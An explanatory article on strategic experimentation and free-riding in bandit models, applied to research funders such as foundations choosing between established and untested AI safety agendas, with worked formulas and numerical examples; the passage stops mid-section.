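# Strategic Experimentation and Free-Riding on Exploration among Research Funders

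## What is strategic experimentation, and why might research funders face it?

Strategic experimentation, a topic in economic theory, concerns people or organisations that must each decide whether to try something unproven. Whoever tries it bears the cost, but all of them can learn from the result.

Suppose five research funders each have $10 million a year to spend. They can support an established research agenda, and all five know roughly what a year of funding for it yields. They can also support an untested agenda, which may be far better or worthless, and nobody can tell which without funding some of the work. Grantees publish their findings, so all five funders can read the results of any project that one of them supports. A funder that spends its budget on the untested agenda for a year gives up a year of dependable results, while the other four learn just as much without giving up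 anything. Each therefore has a reason to let another go first, and the agenda may go untested even though the five together would gain from testing it.

Foundations that fund research on the safety of AI systems could be in this position. Their established agenda might be interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and the untested one might be new theoretical work on how to make an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. The economic models set out the conditions under which such funders would wait for one another, but whether they actually do is an empirical question.

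### One chooser, two options

Economists build the five-funder problem from the two-armed bandit, a simpler problem with a single decision-maker. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A player faces two machines and repeatedly chooses which arm to pull. In the form most relevant to funders, one arm is safe and has a known return, while the other is risky and may prove much better or worthless. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes the player's difficulty as a trade-off between exploration (trying the arms to find the best one) and exploitation (playing the arm that already looks best). Hudja and Woods's *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (2024) gives the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and a new one. Economists usually write "experimentation" where other fields write "exploration".

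A patient chooser will sometimes pick the option that looks worse today. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this through a seller who does not know what customers will pay. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, simplified the problem to two customers who arrive one after the other. As an invented example, suppose that each customer will pay either $100 or only $53, and that the seller considers any share of $100 customers, from none to all, equally likely. Asking $53 always makes a sale. Asking $100 makes a sale half the time on average, for an expected $50, which is $3 worse on the first customer alone.

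The seller can also learn only by asking $100, since everybody accepts $53. If the first customer pays $100, the seller's estimate of the share of customers who would pay that much rises from a half to two thirds, and asking $100 again is worth about $67 on average. If the first customer refuses, the estimate falls to a third and the seller goes back to $53. On average, the second sale now brings in about $60 instead of $53, a gain of nearly $7 in return for the $3 the seller gave up, on average, on the first sale.

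The result depends on the seller's patience. A seller who valued a dollar from the second customer at less than about 44 cents today would take the sure $53 both times. Economists express this impatience as a discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value with waiting. Even a perfectly patient seller would not gain by asking $100 if the lower price were $56.

As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarise it in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild's best-known finding is that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand, even when following the best possible policy over an unlimited future. Learning costs money, and at some point further learning is worth less than it costs. So even a funder with the field to itself would sometimes be right to drop an agenda without finding out whether it was good. When several funders leave an agenda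 unresolved, that alone doesn't show that they explored too little.

Unlike sales, evidence about a research agenda often comes as a long period without success and then, perhaps, a success. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) model this pattern in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. In their model, a good risky option produces successes at random times, and a bad one never produces any. The first success, or breakthrough, therefore proves that the option is good. Until then, each month spent on the risky option lowers the player's belief *p*, the probability that the option is good given the evidence so far. A month spent on the safe option leaves *p* unchanged.

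*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003), an earlier draft of the same paper, works through the case of one player. The best policy is to use the risky option while *p* is above a cut-off and abandon it once *p* falls below. If the safe option yields 1 a year and a good risky option yields 4, a player who considered only today's return would quit when *p* fell below 25%. A player who values the future continues until *p* is some way below that, because the loss from one more month is small when the player can quit at any time, while a breakthrough would raise the player's return permanently. A player who quits gets no new evidence and so never goes back, which sometimes means abandoning a good option. Keller and colleagues show that such mistakes become rarer as the player becomes more patient and as the safe return falls.

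### Several choosers who can see each other's results

Hudja and Woods point out that people have a reason to explore only because they learn about an option by choosing it. That reason disappears if they also get feedback on the options they did not choose, and a neighbour's trial provides such feedback.

Suppose the two customers in the pricing example visit different shops, and the second shopkeeper hears what happened in the first shop. The customers and the information are the same, but now the first shopkeeper would pay the $3 and the second would collect the $7. So the first shopkeeper asks $53, the second learns nothing, and together they are nearly $4 worse off than one owner of both shops would have been.

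Economists call information that everyone can see a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and whoever produced it cannot shut others out. Street lighting is the usual example, and people tend to pay for too little of it when each decides alone. A published research result has both properties, unlike a result that a company keeps to itself. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had volunteers play a game of this sort. They call it a dynamic public-good problem because the information the players share keeps changing as they act, so the value of the next trial of a risky option depends on how the earlier trials went.

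Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the two-armed bandit from one player to many, having circulated a version as a discussion paper in 1993. They identified the free-rider effect, in which a player explores less because others' trials supply the same information without the player having to run them. They also found an opposing encouragement effect, in which a player explores more now so that others will explore sooner. In their model, payoffs fluctuate continuously, so good and bad news both arrive constantly in tiny amounts. This makes the mathematics hard, and they studied only equilibria in which every player behaves alike.

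The 2005 paper by Keller and colleagues replaced the continuous noise with a single decisive breakthrough. Beliefs then follow a known path until the breakthrough comes, so the model has explicit formulas and allows players to behave differently from one another. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, survey the work that followed, including models where the decisive news is a costly failure and models where one success is not conclusive. They judge that the simple models with decisive news already contain the most interesting insights.

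Keller and colleagues compare what players do separately with a cooperative benchmark, which is what they would do to maximise their joint payoff. Five funders acting jointly would keep testing an agenda until the total benefit of one more trial to all five only just covered its cost. Suppose this last trial costs $1 million in forgone results from the established agenda. The information is then worth about $200,000 to each funder. Together they break even, but a funder paying alone would lose $800,000, so a funder that counts only its own gain will have stopped well before this point. Keller and colleagues prove that, under the rules of behaviour described in the next part, the players always fall short of the benchmark, however they divide the work. They can fall short in the amount of exploration, meaning the total time that all players spend on the risky option, or in its intensity, meaning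 how many of them are using it at a given moment.

The benchmark is demanding. No player in these equilibria does worse than a player with no neighbours, since anyone can ignore the others and act alone. Five funders who wait for one another still waste less than five who cannot read each other's results, but they lose part of the gain that sharing made possible.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

Theorists predict what several players will do by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. An equilibrium is "perfect" if this holds in every situation that could arise, including those the players do not expect to reach. This requirement rules out equilibria that rely on threats nobody would carry out. An equilibrium is "Markov" if each player's action depends only on the facts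 that still affect future payoffs. In the bandit models the only such fact is the current belief *p*.

Each of the five funders may therefore use the strategy "support the untested agenda while *p* is above 30%", but not "support it this year because another funder did so last year" or "never support it again if somebody misses a turn". Funders can still take turns if the belief determines whose turn it is. For example, one could explore while *p* falls from 40% to 30%, and another could take over from there.

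Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, give several reasons for using the concept. Games that unfold over time usually have many equilibria, and the Markov condition often removes most of them, which sharpens predictions. The concept also describes the simplest behaviour that is still rational, and it assumes that players ignore past events that no longer affect their payoffs.

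The conclusion depends a good deal on this condition. Research funders remember what others did and have reputations to keep. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that when players can respond to past conduct, fully efficient exploration is possible in some cases but not all. The prediction of too little exploration is best supported for funders who do not base their choices on others' past conduct.

### From players to funders

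Keller and colleagues had practical cases in mind, one of which is close to research funding. Health authorities in several jurisdictions can each prescribe an established drug or a new one that is either much more effective or little better than a placebo. Each authority learns from the others' experience, and the first clear success leads all of them to adopt the new drug. The 2003 draft also mentions research and development by firms, and academics who pursue a common research agenda. The model applies to funders as follows.

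| In the model | For a research funder |
|---|---|
| Player | A foundation, public agency or company with its own research budget |
| Resource | The annual budget, which the funder can split between agendas in any proportion |
| Safe option | An established agenda with a predictable yield |
| Risky option | An untested agenda, good for every funder or for none |
| Payoff | The value the funder places on results from the work it supports |
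| Belief (*p*) | The estimate, shared by all funders, of the chance that the untested agenda is good |
| Breakthrough | A result strong enough to convince everyone that the agenda works |
| Discount rate | How much less a result is worth to the funder if it comes later |

Some rows fit better than others. Few research results convince everybody at once, so the breakthrough is an idealisation. The discount rate covers more than ordinary impatience. A funder who thinks that research on AI safety will only be useful if it arrives within a few years in effect has a high discount rate, and would explore less even if there were no other funders. The model also gives no extra reward for succeeding first and assumes that one funder's success doesn't harm the others, which is why Keller and colleagues distinguish it from patent races. The model therefore suits foundations better than companies in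 direct competition, which a rival's breakthrough may harm.

Whether the theory applies to a given group of funders depends mainly on three assumptions. One is that players care only about their own payoff. A health authority may well care mainly about its own patients. But a charity that wants a disease cured gains from the cure whoever paid for the research, so it may value another funder's success for more than the information it provides.

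In the models, everyone also sees every trial and its result. In research, a grant is often public, but a failed project leaves no paper, so other funders know that somebody tried without knowing the result. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe this case, with visible actions and hidden outcomes, as largely unsolved. If funders could see neither the grants nor the results, they would have nothing to free-ride on, and each would have to repeat the others' failures at its own expense.

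Finally, all players in the model start with the same belief, and because they see the same evidence, they continue to agree. Real funders disagree, often sharply, about which untested agendas are promising. A funder who already thinks an untested agenda is the better use of this year's money has no reason to wait for others to test it, and may start work that a group of more doubtful funders who agreed with each other would have left alone.

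## How much exploration is lost when every funder can learn from the others?

The loss depends on what the established agenda yields, what the untested one would yield if it worked, how soon a good agenda produces a success, and how impatient the funders are. The exponential model of Keller and colleagues uses one number for each.

Each of *N* funders has a budget of one unit a year, which yields *s* if it all goes to the safe option. If it all goes to a good risky option, it produces an average of *λ* successes a year, with an average total value of *g*, which is more than *s*. The funders' successes come independently of one another. The discount rate is *r*. In most of the formulas, *r* and *λ* appear only as the ratio *μ* = *r*/*λ*, which is high when funders are impatient or when even a good risky option is slow to produce a success.

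In an invented example, five funders have *s* = 1, *g* = 4, *λ* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, so that *μ* = 0.5. If the untested agenda is good, it is four times as productive as the established one, but a funder that gave it all its resources would wait five years on average for the first success. A result loses about a tenth of its value with each year of delay. All five funders start out believing that the agenda has a 0.25 probability of being good.

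### How the belief falls

Let *K* be the number of budgets going into the risky option at a given moment, so that *K* = 2.5 if two funders spend everything on it and a third spends half. This is the intensity of exploration. Over a short time d*t*, the chance of a breakthrough is *Kλ* d*t* if the option is good and zero if it is bad. If no breakthrough comes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

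*p* + d*p* = *p*(1 − *Kλ* d*t*) / (1 − *pKλ* d*t*)

The numerator is the probability that the option is good and yet nothing happened. The denominator is the probability that nothing happened, whether the option is good or bad. Subtracting *p* from both sides, and dropping terms too small to matter, leaves

d*p* = −*Kλp*(1 − *p*) d*t*

The belief starts at 0.25 and at first falls at a rate of 0.0375 a year if one funder explores, and five times as fast if all five do.

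The arithmetic is easier with odds. Write Ω(*p*) = (1 − *p*)/*p* for the odds against the option being good, which are 3 to 1 at a belief of 0.25. Call one funder's whole budget for one year a funder-year. Each funder-year without a breakthrough multiplies the odds against by the same factor, about 1.22 in the example. If the funders start at *p*₀ and give up at *p*ₑ, the number of funder-years they spend before giving up is

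*A* = ln[Ω(*p*ₑ)/Ω(*p*₀)] / *λ*

This is the amount of exploration, and it does not depend on the intensity. Ten funder-years without success lower the belief equally whether one funder works for ten years or five funders work for two. The amount also determines the chance of finding out that a good option is good, which is 1 − Ω(*p*₀)/Ω(*p*ₑ). Funders will therefore miss good agendas if they stop at too high a belief, whereas exploring at too low an intensity only delays their discovery.

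### Where a single funder stops

A funder that looks only at this year's return explores when its belief is above the myopic cut-off, *s*/*g*, which is 0.25 in the example. Below that belief, exploring has an opportunity cost of *c*(*p*) = *s* − *gp*, the return the funder gives up by not choosing the safe option. The cost is 0.4 a year at a belief of 0.15 and 0.6 at a belief of 0.10.

The funder gets information in return. Let *u*(*p*) be the payoff it can expect from belief *p* onwards, written as a constant yearly amount, and let *u*′(*p*) be the slope of that payoff as the belief changes. Keller and colleagues show that the benefit of exploring is

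*b*(*p*) = *λp*[*g* − *u*(*p*) − (1 − *p*)*u*′(*p*)] / *r*

Breakthroughs arrive at the rate *λp*, and each would raise the funder's yearly payoff from *u*(*p*) to *g*. The slope term subtracts the slight decline in the funder's prospects while no breakthrough comes. Dividing by *r* gives the present value of a permanent gain.

At the belief where the funder gives up, its payoff is simply *s*. The slope there is zero, because a funder whose payoff was still falling steeply as it approached *s* would have done better to stop at a different point. The benefit then reduces to *p*(*g* − *s*)/*μ*. Setting this equal to the cost, *s* − *gp*, and solving for *p* gives the single-player cut-off:

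*p*₁ = *μs* / [(*μ* + 1)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*]

In the example this is 0.5/5, or 0.10, and cost and benefit both equal 0.6 at that point. A funder working alone would give up once the odds against the agenda had risen from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, which takes 5.5 years (5.5 funder-years). If the agenda is good, the funder has a 67% chance of discovering that before it gives up, and in the remaining third of cases it abandons a good agenda.

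### What five funders would do together

Funders who maximise their joint payoff face the same cost for each funder-year, but *N* of them now benefit from the information. The condition for stopping becomes *Np*(*g* − *s*)/*μ* = *s* − *gp*, and the cooperative cut-off is the same formula with *N* in place of 1:

*p*ₙ = *μs* / [(*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*]

For the five funders this is 0.5/17, or about 0.029, which is odds of 33 to 1 against. They would spend 12.0 funder-years before giving up, and if the agenda is good, they would discover that 91% of the time.

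They would also use those funder-years as quickly as possible. In the joint problem, each extra budget adds the same net benefit, so if one funder should explore at a given belief, all of them should. The five put everything into the risky option until the belief reaches 0.029, which takes 2.4 years without a breakthrough, and then put in nothing.

### Why each funder holds back

At the cooperative cut-off, a funder that explores for a year forgoes results worth 0.88, while each of the five funders gains about 0.18, so the one exploring would lose 0.70 overall. Keller and colleagues base their proof of inefficiency on this gap. As the belief falls towards the cooperative cut-off, the benefit to each of *N* funders shrinks towards one *N*th of the value of the forgone results, so no Markov perfect equilibrium can follow the joint plan to the end.

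The others' exploration also discourages a funder at beliefs where it would have explored on its own. A funder is willing to explore only if its expected payoff is at least

*s* + (number of other budgets in the risky option) × *c*(*p*)

At a belief of 0.15, where the cost is 0.4, a funder will explore alone if it expects a payoff even slightly above 1, the safe return. If four others were already exploring, it would explore only if it expected 2.6. Even under the joint plan, the average payoff from that belief onwards is only 1.25. So the five cannot all explore at 0.15 in any equilibrium, because at least one would prefer to stop and read the others' results.

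Hörner and Skrzypacz explain the same point by supposing that every funder follows the rule that suits a lone funder. In the example, each would explore until the belief fell to 0.10. Just above 0.10, this year's return from the risky option is well below the safe return, and a lone funder continues only for the information. If the other four will supply that information, the fifth does better by choosing the safe option. All five can reason this way, so the rule is not an equilibrium.

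When the belief is below 0.10, the presence of other funders gives no funder a reason to continue. A failed trial lowers the belief further and makes the others less likely to explore, while a success settles the question, so the funder has nothing left to learn from them. The encouragement effect is therefore absent here, although it occurs in models where news is gradual or inconclusive.

### When all funders behave alike

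Keller and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which every funder does the same thing at the same belief. In the middle range of beliefs, each funder splits its budget, because each would want to stop exploring if all of them explored with their whole budgets, and would want to start if none of them explored. The split leaves every funder indifferent between exploring and not exploring.

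This indifference determines each funder's payoff. Starting from a payoff of *s* at the single-player cut-off *p*₁ and working up to higher beliefs, Keller and colleagues obtain

*W*(*p*) = *s* + *μs*{Ω(*p*₁)[1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₁)] − (1 − *p*) ln[Ω(*p*₁)/Ω(*p*)]}

A funder that is indifferent must be exactly at the payoff threshold given earlier, with the other *N* − 1 funders each exploring at the same share *k*. So *W*(*p*) = *s* + (*N* − 1)*k* *c*(*p*), and the share is

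*k*(*p*) = [*W*(*p*) − *s*] / [(*N* − 1)(*s* − *gp*)]

At a belief of 0.15, *W* is 1.053, and each of the five funders puts 0.053/(4 × 0.4), or about 3%, of its budget into the untested agenda. Under the joint plan, each would put in its whole budget. The table gives the total at several beliefs.

| Belief | Share of budget each of the five explores with, acting separately | Budgets in the risky option: five acting separately | One funder alone | Five acting jointly |
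|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 22% | 1.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 3.3% | 0.17 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.02 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The five funders start at full intensity because, at a belief of 0.25, exploring does not lower their expected return. They begin to explore less when the belief falls to about 0.233. When it reaches 0.15, their combined intensity is a sixth of that of a single funder with nobody to learn from.

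Adding funders does not increase the amount of exploration. The formula for *W* does not contain *N*, and exploration ends at the single-player cut-off however many funders there are. Keller and colleagues point out in the 2003 draft that the combined effort of a funder's neighbours is also the same for any *N* in the range where funders split their budgets. At a belief of 0.15, a funder's neighbours together contribute 13% of one budget. With two funders, each contributes 13%, for a total of 27%. With five, the total is only 17%, so adding funders at this belief lowers the intensity of exploration.

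The draft also proves that the belief never reaches the cut-off. Near the cut-off, each funder's share shrinks with the square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance cuts the share to about a quarter. The belief keeps falling, but more and more slowly, and no funder ever withdraws completely. A footnote compares this to joint research papers on which each co-author does less and less work without ever giving up.

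In the example, the five funders take a little over five years to bring the belief down to 0.15 and about 27 years to bring it to 0.12. A lone funder would reach 0.10 and finish after 5.5 years, with a 67% chance of discovering a good agenda. By then, the five funders would have a chance of just under 50%, rising to only a little over 50% after ten years.

| | One funder alone | Five acting separately and alike | Five acting jointly |
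|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which exploration ends | 0.10 | approaches 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Amount of exploration, in funder-years | 5.5 | approaches 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Time until exploration ends | 5.5 years | never ends | 2.4 years |
| Chance of discovering a good agenda | 67% | approaches 67% | 91% |
| Expected payoff per funder, as a yearly amount | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.54 |

The amounts, times and chances in the table are for the case in which no breakthrough ends the search early. The payoffs are averages over all cases. Each of the five funders learns more slowly than a funder with no neighbours but gets a slightly higher payoff, because it pays for so little of the exploration. Pooling results could have raised each funder's payoff by about 0.25 a year, but the funders obtain only a fifth of that. They lose the remaining 0.20 to free-riding, which is a fifth of what the established agenda yields.

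### Taking turns

Funders can do better if they behave differently from one another. Keller and colleagues study equilibria in which each funder, at any given belief, puts its whole budget into one option.

With two funders, A and B, and the other numbers as before, the most unequal equilibrium of this kind runs as follows.

- Both explore while the belief falls from 0.25 to 0.205, which takes about eight months.
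- B explores alone until the belief is 0.188, for about seven months.
- A explores alone from there to 0.10, for about three years and eight months, and then both stop.

A ends up paying for 4.3 of the 5.5 funder-years. Keller and colleagues show that there is no equilibrium in which A does all the solo exploring while B rests, and in the 2003 draft they explain why the roles have to change. A knows that it faces a long and costly stint during which B will learn without paying, so A is in no hurry to begin. B wants that stint to begin sooner, so it is willing to explore for a while to bring the belief down to the level at which A takes over.

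The amount of exploration is the same as before. If the funders take turns only a finite number of times, one of them must run the last trial. That funder can expect no further information from the others, so it stops at 0.10, as a lone funder would. Keller and colleagues find that this holds for any number of players and any finite sequence of turns.

Exploration is more intense, however, when funders take turns than when they all behave alike. At a belief of 0.15, one of the five funders is exploring with its whole budget, which is six times what the five together contribute in the symmetric equilibrium. All exploration ends within 5.5 years. Keller and colleagues prove that, at any belief where funders split their budgets in the symmetric equilibrium, the average payoff is higher in every equilibrium with finitely many turns, including the most unequal one. In the model, five funders who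 each make a token grant do worse on average than five who take turns exploring alone.

Sharing the work evenly helps further. A funder joins another in exploring only if its expected payoff is high enough, and a funder that faces a long period of exploring alone expects less, so it drops out early. If A and B alternate in short turns, neither faces a long period alone, and both keep exploring together until the belief is close to 0.197 rather than 0.205. The improvement in this example is small, shortening a search of nearly five years by about six weeks.

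The funders so far have been identical. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, let two players differ in how effectively they explore. Again, all Markov perfect equilibria have the same amount of exploration but differ in how fast the players can expect to learn the answer. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) let the players' safe payoffs differ instead. If the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player explores down to its own cut-off, and the player with the better safe option explores less. They suggest this may be why new technologies often come from startups rather than established market leaders. By the same reasoning, a foundation with a very productive established programme would leave more of the exploring to a foundation with less to give up.

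### Turns that never end

The argument that exploration must stop at the single-player cut-off assumes there is a last trial. Keller and colleagues found that exploration can continue below the cut-off if there isn't one. Suppose that once the belief falls below 0.10, the funders take turns exploring, and each turn lowers the belief by less than the one before. No funder ever has a last turn, so each can expect more free information from the others if it takes its own turn. If a funder skips its turn, the belief does not fall to the level at which the next funder begins, and exploration halts until the funder that skipped takes its turn. Each turn is small enough that the cost is worth paying to keep the sequence going.

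By taking turns this way, the funders can come as close as they like to the cooperative cut-off of 0.029, and so to the full 12.0 funder-years of exploration. They still explore too slowly, because only one funder explores at a time. Going from 0.10 to 0.029 takes 6.5 funder-years, which means 6.5 years for funders taking turns, compared with 1.3 years under the joint plan.

We can learn little about real funders from this equilibrium. It requires funders to change places infinitely often within a finite time, which is possible only if turns can be arbitrarily short. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, class such equilibria as quirks of continuous time, with no equivalent when players act at fixed intervals. Real funders do act at intervals, because they have grant rounds and annual budgets.

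The shortfall in exploration is harder to escape when time comes in fixed steps. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) studied two players who choose at the same moment in each period and see each other's results. They proved that exploration stops once the belief is below the single-player cut-off, and that the two players together run at most one more trial than a lone player would. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, not only Markov perfect ones, so it also applies to funders who respond to one another's past conduct. In the published version (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015), they add that the players stop at the same belief even if they can coordinate through a mediator.

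Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in a later paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, confirm the result for two players who move alternately. When results are public and the option is bad, every Nash equilibrium has exactly as many trials as a lone player would run, and only their timing varies. Suppose that two funders each decide once a year, six months apart, whether to make a grant to the untested agenda. One grant has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough if the agenda is good, results lose a tenth of their value each year, and the returns and starting belief are as before. By their formulas, the funders give up after five failed grants, whereas they would make seven if they maximised their joint payoff.

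Exploration cannot stop before the single-player cut-off, the point at which a lone funder would stop, because a funder that expected no more trials from the other would gain by running one itself. It cannot continue past that point, because each trial has a fixed size, so there must be a last one, and whoever paid for it would spend more than it was worth to them. Strategies that punish a funder for shirking can raise the intensity of exploration, but Hörner and colleagues show that when one success is conclusive, exploration stops at the same cut-off even under the best of these strategies if the interval between decisions is very short.

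### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Since funders acting separately stop at the single-player cut-off, the two cut-off formulas give the missing amount of exploration directly. The odds against the agenda at the cut-off are (*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*)/(*μs*) for funders acting jointly, and the same expression with 1 in place of *N* for a lone funder. When the starting belief is above both cut-offs, the funder-years lost are therefore

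ln[(*μ* + *N*)/(*μ* + 1)] / *λ*

The shortfall is 6.5 funder-years in the example. The returns *s* and *g* cancel out, so it does not depend on how much better the untested agenda might be. It grows with the number of funders, but more slowly with each one added. Two funders lose about 2.6 funder-years, and ten lose about 9.7. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which free-riding multiplies the chance of abandoning a good agenda. For the five funders in the example, this factor is 3.7, which raises the chance from 9% to 33%.

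Impatient funders lose fewer funder-years of exploration than patient ones, because they would not explore for long even if they cooperated. Suppose the five funders expect results to lose value quickly and have a discount rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1. They would spend only 5.5 funder-years on the agenda if they acted jointly, and they spend 1.7 acting separately. The loss is a larger share of what they would have spent jointly than it is for patient funders.

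The kind of harm depends on the starting belief. If the five funders initially think the agenda is as likely to be good as bad, those acting separately will eventually discover a good agenda 89% of the time, against 97% for those acting jointly, so most of the harm is delay. A starting belief of 0.05 lies between the two cut-offs, so funders acting separately would never try the agenda, while those acting jointly would spend up to 2.8 funder-years on it and have a 42% chance of discovering it if it was good.

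## When does one funder's trial lead others to explore more?

In the exponential model, no funder runs a trial below the single-player cut-off in the hope of reviving the others' interest, because a success settles the question. Most research results are less decisive. An untested agenda may produce a promising paper and then a disappointing one, each changing funders' confidence only a little. A funder may then run a trial in the hope that a good result will bring others back to the agenda and that their work will help it decide whether to continue, which is called the encouragement effect.

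### Gradual news

In Bolton and Harris's model, the risky option has either a high or a low average return, and random noise constantly pushes the actual return above or below that average. The belief *p* therefore moves up and down all the time, instead of sliding down until a breakthrough comes. If *K* budgets are going into the risky option, the change in belief over a short time d*t* has variance

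*K* [*Dp*(1 − *p*)/*σ*]² d*t*

where *D* is the difference between the high and low averages and *σ* is the size of the noise. Two funders exploring together move the belief twice as fast, in this sense, as one funder alone.

Suppose five funders have come to doubt an agenda, and their belief that it is good has fallen just below the point where a lone funder would give up. One of them considers paying for a little more work. If the results are slightly better than expected, the belief rises and the other four start exploring again. The first funder can then learn from the other four programmes while it is still unsure whether the agenda is good. According to Bolton and Harris, a player explores more now so that information from the others' trials becomes available sooner.

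Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, identify two conditions for the effect. The pioneer's trial must make the others more likely to return to the risky option, and what they then do must be valuable to the pioneer. In the exponential model, a pioneer's breakthrough brings the others back, but their trials then give the pioneer no new information.

Free-riding persists when news is gradual. When all players in Bolton and Harris's model behave alike, they continue past the point where a lone player would stop, but they still give up too early and explore too little until then. Adding players strengthens both the encouragement to continue and the free-riding. Li (2023), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, points out that free-riding dominates as the number of players grows, with each player's share of exploration shrinking towards zero at every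 belief where the risky option currently has the lower expected return.

### Successes that are encouraging but not conclusive

Bolton and Harris established the encouragement effect only for the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Keller and Rady proved it for every Markov perfect equilibrium of a different model, in which news arrives as separate successes that even a bad option can produce. Their examples of such successes include a completed paper in a longer research agenda and one of several crucial proofs within a paper.

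A good option produces successes at the rate *λ*₁ and a bad one at the lower rate *λ*₀. Each success multiplies the odds that the option is good by *λ*₁/*λ*₀. Between successes, the funders' belief that it is good falls as in the exponential model, with *λ*₁ − *λ*₀ in place of *λ*. If *λ*₀ is zero, one success proves that the option is good, and the two models are the same.

In one of Keller and Rady's numerical examples, the safe option yields 1.5 per period, and the risky option yields 3 if it is good and 1 if it is bad. A good option produces three times as many successes as a bad one, so each success triples the odds that the option is good. The discount rate is 1 per period, which makes the players quite impatient. Their formulas imply that a lone funder would stop exploring when its belief that the option is good fell to 0.162. One more success would then raise that belief to 0.37.

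At 0.162, the lone funder gives up returns of 0.175 per period by exploring. Successes arrive at a rate of 0.66 per period, and each would raise the funder's expected payoff by 0.264, from 1.5 to 1.764. The expected gain per period is therefore 0.66 × 0.264, or about 0.175, so the funder breaks even.

Now suppose there is a second funder. After a success, both would explore with their whole budgets, so the pioneer would learn from two programmes instead of one. If the two behave alike, the pioneer's payoff after a success is about 1.784. The expected gain is then 0.188, which exceeds the cost, so the pioneer continues where a lone funder would have stopped. Keller and Rady's general proof uses the same comparison. All exploration could end at the single-player cut-off only if a success were worth no more to a member of a group than to a lone player. It is worth more, so in every Markov perfect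 equilibrium at least one player continues below that cut-off.

The extra exploration can be small. With the same returns and discount rate, the formulas give these stopping points:

| Number of funders | Acting separately and alike | Acting jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.157 | 0.082 |

With five funders, encouragement moves the stopping point only about 7% of the way from where a lone funder stops to where the group should stop. The percentage depends on the numbers used, but Keller and Rady prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium is inefficient, for the same reason as in the exponential model.

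Encouragement makes it easier for funders to gain by taking turns. In the exponential model, unless the turns never end, the funder that runs the last trials pays for them alone and is worse off just before the end than if all the funders had behaved alike. In the Poisson model, funders who take short turns keep running trials until their belief falls lower than it would if they behaved alike, and all of them can be better off.

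Taking turns works better because a funder gains less by holding back. When all funders behave alike, they explore more at higher beliefs. A funder that cuts its effort slows the fall in the belief, which keeps the others working harder for longer. When funders take turns, a funder that skips its turn only delays the next funder's turn.

Keller and Rady calculated equilibria for two players in which the one who runs the last trials gets a higher payoff after a success than the other does. That player is willing to continue to a lower belief, but the other expects less and so stops exploring alongside it at a higher belief. Average payoffs rise when the players are pessimistic and fall when they are optimistic. Keller and Rady conjecture that no single equilibrium is best at every belief.

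### Why the effect needs impatience

If the pioneer experiments to get the others' information sooner, that motive should disappear when players do not mind waiting. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) confirms this in a model without discounting. Players minimise the total shortfall between their returns and what they would have earned had they known the truth from the start. They also receive a small, free flow of information from outside the group, which in research could be journal articles or patents.

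The equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike has a simple formula. Let *m*(*p*) be the expected return from the risky option today, and let *f*(*p*) be the average return of a funder that knew the truth and chose accordingly. The incentive to explore is

*I*(*p*) = [*f*(*p*) − *s*] / [*s* − *m*(*p*)]

The numerator is the value of knowing the truth and the denominator is the cost of exploring. If the outside information is worth *k*₀ budgets of exploration, each of *N* players explores with the share

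*k*(*p*) = [*I*(*p*) − *k*₀] / (*N* − 1)

of its budget, or with nothing if the formula gives a negative number, or with everything if it gives more than 1.

If the safe option yields 1, the risky option yields 4 when good and nothing when bad, and *k*₀ is 0.2, then *I* is 1.125 at a belief of 0.15. With two funders, each spends 93% of its budget on exploration. With five, each spends 23%, and with ten, 10%. Total exploration falls from 1.85 budgets to 1.16 and then to 1.03. Exploration ends at a belief of 0.053 for any number of funders, including one.

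Funders also free-ride on the outside information. If *k*₀ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, five funders would each explore a little more at a belief of 0.15 and not stop until the belief fell to about 0.03. This suggests that a private foundation has less reason to test an agenda if universities are likely to publish on it anyway.

Patient funders put more weight on what they learn, so they are willing to explore even when they think success is less likely. But they have less reason to get others to explore sooner, so the extra exploration due to encouragement disappears as the discount rate approaches zero.

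### What a funder gains by only watching

A funder might run no trials and only observe those of others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) measures what such an observer gains in a standard computer science problem, where players repeatedly choose among several options with unknown average rewards. It measures a player's losses by regret, the difference between the reward from always choosing the best option and the reward the player gets.

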